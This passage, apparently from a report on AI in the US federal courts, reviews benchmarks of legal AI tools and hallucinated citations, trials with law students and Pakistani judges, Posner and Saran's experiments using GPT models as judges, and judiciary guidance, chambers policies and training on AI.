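The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its tests ended before LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI and, according to LLRX, also predate Protégé (January 2025) and the current CoCounsel (August 2025). Both companies say their tools have improved significantly. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), gives the same 17–33% range from the same tests. That range also depends on the mix of questions. In 2024, a chambers might have seen fewer errors if it rarely asked questions with false premises, or more if it mostly asked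 about conflicts between circuits.

Thomson Reuters now says it tests for the kind of error the Stanford team found. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes an internal benchmark of several hundred tasks written by lawyers. The benchmark checks what CoCounsel cited, where it found the source and whether the source supports the claim. But Alexander, who directs CoCounsel's reliability work, gives no scores, so a court can't use the benchmark to decide how much to trust the product.

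Errors have also reached the courts since the newer products came out. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's April 2026 CoCounsel case appears to have used the tool after August 2025. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

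### AI against lawyers in 2025

In *VLAIR* (July 2025), the testing company Vals AI compared AI products with practising lawyers on 200 questions from large law firms, one of which it later discarded. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Half of the score was for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation.

Three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products' main advantage was in their sources, where they averaged six points higher than ChatGPT. Overall, the four AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

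This result weakens the case for treating human research as the safe alternative, but it doesn't show that AI is better at research. The lawyers gave fewer answers that scored zero, and they did better on four of the ten types of question, where context and judgement mattered more. Vals AI thinks they lost points because their answers, which tended to be short, left out elements on the graders' reference list. All the AI products except ChatGPT scored lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

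The Vals AI benchmark included no products from the companies whose tools judges use most. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the published scores may favour companies that expected to do well. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

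### A stricter test of current models

The same company published a much harder test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 research questions, which took about four hours of lawyers' time per question. One question is about a Virginia haulage company that leases two refrigerated trailers. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt and the haulage company stops paying the finance firm that owns the trailers. A correct answer has to explain that the haulage company must keep paying, because Virginia law treats this kind of lease differently from an ordinary rental.

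Each question comes with a list of points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. An answer passes only if it has all of them and its citations check out. This is a demanding standard. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of nine points right, and the points were independent, it would pass only 39% of the time:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

The researchers gave 13 general-purpose models a search engine, a free database of court opinions and up to three hours per question. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, earning 85.4% of the available points, but it gave a fully correct answer to only 42.9% of the questions. Averaged over all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the points the lawyers had marked as most important. Another 4.3% had every required point but failed because a link was invalid or led to the wrong authority.

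Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42.9% of the questions when it could search and 8.7% without any tools. Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities. On average, the models passed 20.4% of these questions and 29.9% of the rest. Judges routinely have to resolve such conflicts, since the two sides in a contested motion usually cite different cases.

Scores have risen quickly. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a public ranking, listed 91 models on 5 November 2026, all tested on the 208 questions that the company keeps private. A selection:

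| Model | Fully correct | Average time per question | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | 52 minutes | $8.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | 5 minutes | $0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 31 minutes | $6.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | 77 minutes | $21.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.8% | 12 minutes | $2.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 25 minutes | $10.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.7% | 4 minutes | $1.10 |

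Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dates from February 2026, two months after the judges answered the survey, so Google's best score rose from 20.7% to 55.8% in about nine months. Only one question separates first and second place, so the leading models are too close to rank. Newer models don't always do better on this test, as GPT-6 Astra's score shows. Speed also matters, since some San Diego judges turned to chatbots because they couldn't wait ten minutes for CoCounsel. Muse Spark 1.3 Max nearly matched the top score in five minutes.

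An answer fails this test if it leaves out one required point, whereas the Stanford team counted a partly correct answer as correct as long as nothing in it was false. A tool could therefore have a perfect record on the Stanford measure and fail half the questions here. The 55.8% score does not imply a hallucination rate of 44.2%, or show that today's models are worse than Lexis+ AI was in 2024, when it scored 65%.

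The grading also has weaknesses. A language model, GPT-5.4, marks the answers. In a trial, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of the points. The lawyers agreed with one another on 83.4%, which means that competent lawyers often disagree about whether an answer contains a given point. A checklist may also reward long answers. Drozdov and colleagues found that answer length was the only measure of effort that correlated with higher scores.

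The ranking covers only general models with a standard set of search tools. It leaves out Westlaw, CoCounsel and Protégé, which is a more important gap for judges. Those products might do better because they have much better databases, but Westlaw's state-law survey tool did worse than Claude Fable 5 in Ho and Martin's single comparison. There seems to be no public, independent test of the current products on a large set of questions.

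A European study suggests that a legal research tool's reliability depends partly on how it searches for sources. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that combined four models with two ways of searching European privacy law and a national civil code. With keyword search, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20% of its answers on privacy law. With a search method that matches meaning instead of words, the figure was 36%. The models are now old and the questions weren't about American law, but the result is still a good reason not to judge a legal product by its model alone.

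### Invented cases, misread holdings and missing cases

An invented case is the easiest error to catch because a clerk with a good database can look up the citation in seconds. In a test reported in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a free case-law database could not match 132 genuine citations, and one AI checker wrongly flagged about two thirds of them as fake. Judges rarely face this problem because they have Westlaw or Lexis.

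The share of invented citations has not fallen steadily as models have improved. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had served as the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were fake or had the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there was more to check. The experiment did not cover models from 2026.

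A misread holding takes longer to catch than an invented case because someone has to read the opinion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure and argues that evaluators should check whether each authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the case. Demir reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and that in 933 of them (42%) someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

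Even the standard check for whether a case is still good law can miss such an error. In one of the Stanford team's examples, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that had described *Casey*. LexisNexis's citation service marked that case with a positive symbol because no court had overturned it, so a clerk who checked the link and the symbol would not have found the error.

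A missing case is even harder to notice. An AI memo could describe four precedents correctly and omit a fifth that should decide the motion. The court would find the fifth only through a separate search or a lawyer's brief that cites it.

Demir tested language models on passages from real opinions with the description of a cited case's holding blanked out. The models had to pick the right holding from a list or answer that none fitted. When Demir removed the right holding from the list, six models still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of the items. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and they could not search, so the percentages don't apply to CoCounsel. But the pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training rewards guessing. A clerk who asks a tool for a case that supports a proposition will probably get one even if no good one exists.

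AI can also help with the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI systems look for them. GPT-5, with access to a case-law database and the web, found 84.4% of the errors. It found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misdescribed holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. It also raised many false alarms, as only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different set-up, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. Neither system looked for missing cases.

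### How many errors survive a check

The number of flawed answers that get past a checker depends on two rates:

surviving errors = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a tool makes a mistake in 17% of its answers and the checker catches 85% of those, then of 100 answers

100 × 0.17 × (1 − 0.85) ≈ 2.6

are still wrong after the check. The table varies both numbers. The error rates of 17% and 33% are the ends of the old Stanford range, and 5% stands for a much better tool.

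| Answers with an error | Checker catches 50% | Checker catches 85% | Checker catches 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 16.5 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 17% | 8.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A careful checker using a poor tool misses fewer errors (1.7) than a careless checker using a good one (2.5). Even at a low error rate, a chambers that put 20 questions a week to the tool in the example would have about 26 wrong answers a year that had passed a check, though many would never affect an order.

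Clerks may catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as the tool improves, because people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 33% to 17%, and the clerk, reassured, now catches 60% of the errors instead of 85%. The number of errors the clerk misses rises from 5.0 to 6.8 per 100 answers. In this example, the new version reduces missed errors only if the clerk still catches at least 71% of its errors.

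A single catch rate also hides the differences between types of error. If the 17 flawed answers consisted of 5 with invented cases, 8 with misread holdings and 4 with a missing case, a clerk who only looked up the citations would catch the first 5 and leave 12. A clerk who also read the opinions and spotted 7 of the 8 misread holdings would leave 5, including the 4 with a missing case, which only fresh research would reveal. A vendor that eliminated invented cases would not reduce the number left, because this clerk already catches all of them.

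These figures are made up, because no study has measured how many AI errors law clerks catch. Courts could measure this at little expense by planting known errors in practice memos, though they would also have to count the time spent checking. Magesh and colleagues quote an assessment of AI products at law firms, which found that the need to verify answers made efficiency gains "difficult to measure".

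### How far Posner's objection still holds

Posner is still right that the tools make mistakes. The best model on the November 2026 ranking missed at least one required point, or failed on its sources, in 44% of its answers. That is a strong argument against relying on an AI answer nobody has checked, but a much weaker one against using AI for research at all, because clerks also miss cases and misread holdings, and in 2025 the AI products scored higher than lawyers working without AI. A clerk who researches a question and then compares the result with an AI tool's will probably miss less than either would alone.

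Whether a chambers is taking too great a risk also depends on the product it uses, and judges have too little information about these products. The judiciary could ask vendors for results on an independent test before it renews a contract. Vals AI already licenses 200 questions from its benchmark for private use, and a court could also write its own questions from decided cases.

More accurate models would address only some of judges' concerns, because the judge who signs an order would still be accountable for any errors left in it.

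Confidentiality is largely separate from accuracy. Entering a sealed exhibit into a public chatbot exposes it, however accurate the summary is. One surveyed judge wanted a tool for the judiciary "that does not share information", and another was open to systems that keep everything inside the courts. Courts can get such protections with existing models through contracts and technical controls.

Clerks could lose more practice as the tools get better, because fewer errors give them less reason to do their own research. One very concerned judge wrote that judges and clerks need "a diet of research and analysis" to keep their critical thinking skills. The survey comments are opinions and don't show that anyone's skills have declined, but the worry is reasonable. Losing those skills could also affect accuracy, because a clerk notices that a case is missing mainly by knowing the field or having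 searched it before. Chambers could protect that skill by having clerks research some questions without AI before they look at the tool's answer. Comparing the two would also show the judge what the tool tends to leave out.

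## Experiments on AI-assisted legal work and AI judging

The Northwestern survey asked judges whether they use AI, so it can't show whether AI makes their work better or worse. Comparing the rulings of users and non-users wouldn't show this either, because judges who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning the tool by chance. Researchers have run such trials with law students and with judges in Pakistan, but apparently not with American federal judges or their clerks.

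### Law students with and without AI

In an early trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They timed the students and graded the work blind. Students with GPT-4 were much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

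Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, then led a trial of newer tools with Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their paper, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool that only one judge in the Northwestern survey had used.

The trial had 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each did six tasks, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, arranged at random. That makes 254 pieces of work per condition, about 42 for each task. The tasks included writing an email to a client, drafting a contract or legal memo, and analysing a complaint.

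LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks and made students more efficient on nearly all of them. A later literature review by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran puts productivity gains at roughly 30% to over 100%, depending on the task. If productivity means output per hour, a 30% gain cuts the time for the same work by about 23% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3), and a 100% gain halves it.

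The available comparison on invented sources comes from an interested party, vLex, the company behind Vincent. Its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) says that students using Vincent produced far fewer hallucinations than those using o1-preview, and fewer even than students working without AI. Because Vincent retrieves sources, one would expect the gap between the two tools, but the claim that students using Vincent also did better than unaided students needs more caution.

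These students resemble new law clerks, many of whom left law school a few months earlier. The tasks are less like a clerk's work. Barry (2024) describes them in the trial's public registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, as typical work for a junior associate at a law firm. Unlike an associate, who writes for one side, a clerk has to test both sides' arguments against the record and might spend days on a motion.

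A newer trial addresses the worry that clerks who rely on AI will stop learning to reason. Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues published it on 5 April 2026, according to Midwest Frontier AI, a site whose author gave feedback on the study. About 100 second- and third-year law students took part. AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and students who had it in the early stages understood the underlying legal principles no worse afterwards, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Schwarcz thinks AI helped by giving them a better grasp of the legal framework.

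This is encouraging, but a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate loss of understanding. With two groups of 50, researchers have a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference only if it is at least about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.56 standard deviations

which is enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 30%. The judges who worry about atrophying skills also have years of habit in mind, and one experiment can't reproduce that.

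### A trial with judges in Pakistan

The largest trial with working judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani opinions and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on using it.
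- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got only the general course.

Access without specific training had little effect. Judges in the general course who had JudgeGPT sent about 25 prompts each, while those given the targeted lectures sent about 212. The lectures also led judges to use it more for summarising and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where hallucinations are more likely.

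Mehmood and colleagues had to use district-level records, which ended in December 2024, to see whether courts decided more cases. They compared districts by the share of their judges who were in the first group to get the targeted training, in March 2024. In the median district, where that share was about 20%, they estimated that courts decided 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

That estimate looks too large given how little judges used JudgeGPT. If it helped only the judges who had it, each must have closed about 32% more cases (0.063 ÷ 0.20), or about 36 extra a month, since the average judge in the trial decided 115 a month. Yet judges with the targeted training sent only about 22 prompts a month (a little over 200 in 40 weeks). Unless one prompt often helped with several cases, something else probably contributed. Judges volunteered for the programme, so the share with JudgeGPT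 in each district depended partly on local enthusiasm. However, the researchers found only small differences between districts before 2024.

Quality did not seem to suffer. The rate of appeals barely changed, though it will take years to learn how many appeals succeed. The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But judges submitted the opinions as coursework, so they may have chosen their better ones.

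Unlike trials with students, this study involved real judges with real cases in a common-law system. But they worked in very different conditions from US federal judges. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and its trial judges have little help with research or drafting. Federal judges already have clerks for that work, so the same tool might save the clerks time without producing more rulings. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to richer countries.

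### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

Posner, the law professor who objected to judges' use of AI, has also tested how AI performs as a judge. In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

The case closely followed a real one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding an army that attacked civilians. On appeal, the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

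- **Precedent.** Some judges received an earlier decision that required no such proof, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received one that did require it, which favoured reversal.
- **Sympathy.** The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither description was supposed to matter legally.

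Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, too long for the model, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The judges had the full documents but only an hour to decide. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 law students.

This table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report:

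| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |

Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, who upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant 93% of the time and that of the sympathetic one 56% of the time. GPT-4o upheld them 84% and 90% of the time, a small difference in the opposite direction. Precedent influenced GPT-4o, which upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when precedent favoured doing so and in 76% when it did not. Precedent had no significant effect on the judges.

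GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about 38 of the 50 runs where precedent favoured reversing it. Posner's remark in an April 2026 lecture that the AI "simply followed the law" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*) is therefore too strong for this experiment. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so upholding was not necessarily a mistake, but the students responded to precedent more than GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards affirming.

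The evidence about the judges is also thin. The 40% figure seems to be four judges out of ten. Spamann and Klöhn found three judges who voted to reverse although their written reasons supported the opposite outcome. The published rates imply only eight reversals by judges. If those rates count the three votes as reversals, more than a third of the reversals were slips, and at least one was in that group of ten.

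Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to take into account that sympathy influences real judges, it often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. It also failed to predict the judges' behaviour. When they asked it how 25 federal judges would vote, it answered that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in each of the four versions.

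### GPT-5 and the car accident

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a follow-up accepted in October 2026, uses an experiment about an ordinary car accident, which is closer to a federal judge's usual work than a war crimes appeal. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run the experiment with 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018.

In this case, a passenger suffers serious injuries and sues the driver, her friend. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. Nebraska law allows the full amount, but Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to choose which state's law applies. Some participants sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to mean the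 state where both friends lived. They also varied the location of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic.

The models differed widely in how often they reached the answer that the designers considered correct:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
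| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 gave the correct answer in all 200 runs. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. It apparently applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the local rule.

The judges' 52% probably understates their performance. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's flexible standard has only one right answer, since a judge could reasonably give more weight to the place of the accident. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for judgment. The published differences imply that judges followed it 33%, 100%, 100% and 75% of the time in the four Wyoming versions, an average of 77%. The same calculation for South Dakota gives 45%. The Wyoming average is therefore a fairer figure to compare with GPT-5's 100%.

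Some of the remaining errors were probably mistakes, such as confusing where the plaintiff lived. Others may have been deliberate. The judges chose Kansas law, with its cap, in 31% of cases, although it was the correct choice in 46% according to the designers. Judges who had just read about the plaintiff's injuries may have thought it unjust to cut her award by two thirds.

### Whether strict rule-following makes a good judge

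People who favour AI judging can point out that GPT-5 treated similar cases alike, and that neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4o favoured the more likeable party. An unpopular defendant has reason to want such a judge. Another study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, found that sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied much less than those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence.

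However, consistency is easier for a model, because running one model many times is more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly than asking many judges. A model can also be consistently wrong, as GPT-4.1 was in Wyoming.

Posner reads the experiments mainly as a warning. Law students also follow rules closely, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In his view, experienced judges depart from a rule when it would produce an injustice, but a model trained on published opinions learns only the official account, in which judges apply the law. The Kansas cap supports his view, since the state's supreme court struck it down in 2019, after the judges had taken part, for violating the right to a jury trial.

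This argument works better for the accident than for the war crimes appeal. A judge who thinks that injured people deserve full compensation can apply that principle to every plaintiff. Leniency towards a remorseful officer is harder to defend when the only question is what the prosecution had to prove, although Posner and Saran note that remorse might bear on his state of mind. The accident experiment also had twice as many judges, and sympathy had no significant effect on them, so the evidence that federal judges favour sympathetic parties is weaker than the first experiment suggests.

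*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) includes a summary, written by Claude, of the two professors' first paper. Claude suggested that AI could be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable and emotion might cloud judgment. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they were "skeptical that there are many such cases".

Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Missouri, discussed the first experiment in an August 2025 column with Rapoport in *Cyber-U*. She said that if the law compels a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it", which sounds closer to GPT-5 than to the judges in the accident experiment. She also said she often expects to rule one way but rules the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. Neither experiment included a hearing, and the judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult, so both experiments leave out much of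 how chambers reach a decision.

### Whether an AI draft sways the judge

Few federal judges let AI decide cases, so a more pressing question is whether AI's advice changes judges' decisions. Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they gave judges an AI-written memo or draft and measured its effect on the ruling.

The closest evidence comes from the prompts Pakistani judges typed into JudgeGPT. Mehmood and colleagues classified nearly 60% of them as requests for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge left more of the substance to JudgeGPT, asking for the right decision, the reasoning, or an opinion drafted with little guidance. The targeted training seems to have encouraged judges to decide before asking for help. The prompts show what judges asked for but not whether they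 accepted the answers.

If vLex's comparison covers the answers that students handed in during the trial, then some students using o1-preview failed to remove its invented sources. Those students had less at stake than a clerk does, and no one else checked their answers first.

Courts have longer experience with pretrial risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime if released. Much of the older research on algorithms in court compared such predictions with judges' decisions. The effect of a score is a poor guide to the effect of a draft, because a score covers one narrow question and a judge can quickly read and overrule it. A draft contains a selection of facts, a framing of the issue and a set of reasons, so it can influence even a judge who rejects its conclusion.

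An experiment on this would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give every judge the same motion and record, then randomly attach an AI memo that recommends either granting or denying it. Suppose 70% of judges grant the motion after the first memo and 45% after the second, so that the memo's recommendation shifts the result by 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that large, each group would need about

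7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.25² ≈ 57 judges

or about 115 in all, close to the number who answered the Northwestern survey. The secure testing platform that Ho and Martin want for the courts could host such a study. It should also include memos written by law clerks, because a judge may be just as easily swayed by a clerk's recommendation.

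## Guidance, training and chambers rules

When federal judges answered the Northwestern survey, they had interim guidance on AI but apparently no binding national rule on its use. The judiciary's AI task force had prepared the guidance, and the courts had received it four months earlier, on 31 July 2025. Each district could add its own policy, and each judge decided how the clerks in chambers could use AI.

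### The interim guidance of July 2025

Outsiders know the guidance mainly from a letter that Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, sent to Senator Grassley on 21 October 2025, after the senator asked about errors in two judges' orders. According to Conrad, the task force gave judges, staff and courts this advice, among other things:

- Do not delegate core judicial functions to AI, including decision-making.
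- Take extreme care when using AI on novel legal questions.
- Review and independently verify everything AI produces.
- Remember that people who use AI, and people who approve its use, are accountable for the work.
- Consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom.
- Consider defining the tasks for which people may use locally approved tools.

Conrad wrote that the task force's guidance aims to allow judges to use and experiment with AI while protecting the integrity and independence of the courts. FedScoop, which covers government technology, also emphasised in its report on the letter that the guidance allows AI.

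Conrad's letter gives advice about core functions but leaves open whether drafting an opinion is one of them. Rodriguez told Law360 that he does not use AI for any adjudicative tasks, though he sometimes has it draft a ruling he has already decided. Both can be true if deciding and drafting are separate tasks, but a judge who considers writing the reasons part of deciding would say that Rodriguez had delegated a core function.

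The warning about novel questions is easier to apply. Suppose the warehouse supervisor's only evidence of age bias is a remark in a performance review that a manager generated with AI. There may be no controlling precedent on whether the remark counts as the manager's own view. A research tool could present the nearest case as if it settled the point, and a clerk who looked up the case would find it was real and still good law.

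The guidance is advice, and Conrad called its contents "suggestions". His letter lists several ways judges can respond to lawyers who misuse AI, such as sanctioning them under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure or referring them to a state bar. It names no comparable penalty for a judge who signs an order that cites an invented case, although a separate federal law lets anyone file a misconduct complaint against a judge.

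Judges also have no general duty to disclose their use of AI. A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the advice, and the parties may never learn that AI summarised their evidence. According to InternetUA's summary of a Reuters report, the judiciary had not published the guidance by September 2026, so the parties could not compare the judge's conduct with it.

Some judges seem to have missed the guidance or found it too vague to act on. One surveyed judge had banned generative AI in chambers until "we get clear directions from the AO" (the Administrative Office), although the office had sent out the guidance four months earlier. None of the judges who described their chambers policies in the survey mentioned the guidance by name. In 2026 Rodriguez told Law360 that "there are no standards right now" and that nobody was giving judges any guidance. That is an overstatement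 unless he meant rules a judge could apply to a particular tool and task.

### What judges allowed in chambers

The survey asked judges about their policy for the people who work for them, and 108 answered:

| Policy on AI in chambers | Judges | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted and encouraged | 8 | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 28 | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 19 | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 22 | 20.4% |
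| No official policy | 26 | 24.1% |
| No one works in my chambers | 5 | 4.6% |

Jaitley and colleagues give the percentages for every row except the last, which is the remainder. A third of the judges (36) permitted AI, with or without encouraging it, and slightly more (41, or 38%) prohibited or discouraged it.

The researchers acknowledge that "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous and think "Prohibited but no formal policy" would have been clearer. But a judge who dislikes AI and leaves the choice to the clerks fits only the first phrase. The ambiguity affects the paper's statement that up to 41.7% of judges have no official policy, because that figure includes the 19 judges who discourage AI as well as the 26 who said they had no policy. One of the 19 wrote "Allowed with special permission", which sounds like a policy.

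Only 2 of 30 bankruptcy judges banned AI, compared with 8 of 30 magistrate judges and 11 of 42 district judges. The gap of about 20 points between bankruptcy and district judges is slightly larger than its margin of error (about 16 points), but two more bans among the bankruptcy judges would have brought it within the margin. Bankruptcy judges were also more likely than district judges to have no policy at all (10 of 30 compared with 6 of 42), so many of their clerks may have had no rule to follow.

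### How "permitted" and "prohibited" overlap

Judges could also describe their policies in their own words. These five judges each chose a different answer:

| Answer chosen | What the judge described |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted and encouraged | AI may not generate the content of orders, opinions or communications |
| Permitted | Clerks may research with AI, but people do the reasoning and writing |
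| Discouraged | AI only for research, and only if someone verifies the sources |
| Formally prohibited | Clerks may use AI in Westlaw for research but for nothing else |
| No official policy | Staff may use Westlaw or Lexis products for research but not for drafting |

A clerk could work in almost the same way in each of the last four chambers. The 20.4% of judges who formally prohibit AI therefore include some whose clerks use it, and the 33.3% who permit it include some who set strict limits. Other bans were much stricter. One judge expressly prohibited AI, and another allowed it for a birthday poem but not for anything related to a case.

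The judges who discouraged AI varied just as much. One used it to summarise and transcribe hearings, while another wrote that it was "absolutely not used" for research or for drafting orders and opinions. A third judge said only that the district's administrators had not provided access, which doesn't show what the judge thought of AI.

At least one judge imposed a ban after letting law clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel. The judge and clerks agreed that the risks of using AI for case research and decisions outweighed the benefits. This ban is more informative than one from a judge who has never tried the tools, though this judge didn't say what went wrong.

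Another judge, who had no official policy, took nearly the opposite approach and let anyone in chambers use AI, search Google or call a cousin, as long as the arguments and citations were sound. "I care about the result being correct," the judge wrote. This approach does not address confidentiality.

A future survey could avoid most of this confusion by asking about each use of each tool separately, such as whether clerks may use Westlaw's AI for research or ChatGPT to edit a draft. Chambers could write their rules the same way, and the interim guidance already asks courts to consider defining tasks for approved tools.

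### Training

The survey also asked whether "the court administration" had provided training on AI tools. Of the 108 judges who answered, 31 had attended training and 11 had been offered it but did not attend. Another 49 said there had been none, and 17 were not sure. The paper's 61.1% figure combines these last two groups.

Jaitley and colleagues report the answers on training under the heading "AI training has not been offered to most judges". The answers don't quite support that, since only 45% said they had not been offered any. Some of the 17 who were unsure may have overlooked an invitation. The question also left out training from other sources, so a judge who had taken a university course could truthfully have answered "no".

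District judges were the least likely to have attended training: 7 of 42 (17%) had, compared with 12 of 30 magistrate judges (40%) and 11 of 30 bankruptcy judges (37%). Ten district judges did not know whether their court had offered any. District judges hold most federal trials, and they hire and supervise the clerks who do much of the research.

Of the 42 judges who remembered being offered training, 31 (74%) took it. Several judges also asked for training in their comments, including one who wrote, "We need training." The trial in Pakistan suggests that training can change how judges use AI as well as how much they use it.

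More courses have become available since then, but few judges have to take them. ABA Journal reports that the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts launched an educational programme for judges in late October 2025. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to courts, so judges should probably not rely on it alone for advice on which tools to trust. Rodriguez recommends a free National Center for State Courts course on the basics and ethics of AI, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). He also called the courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms and training judges to use them.

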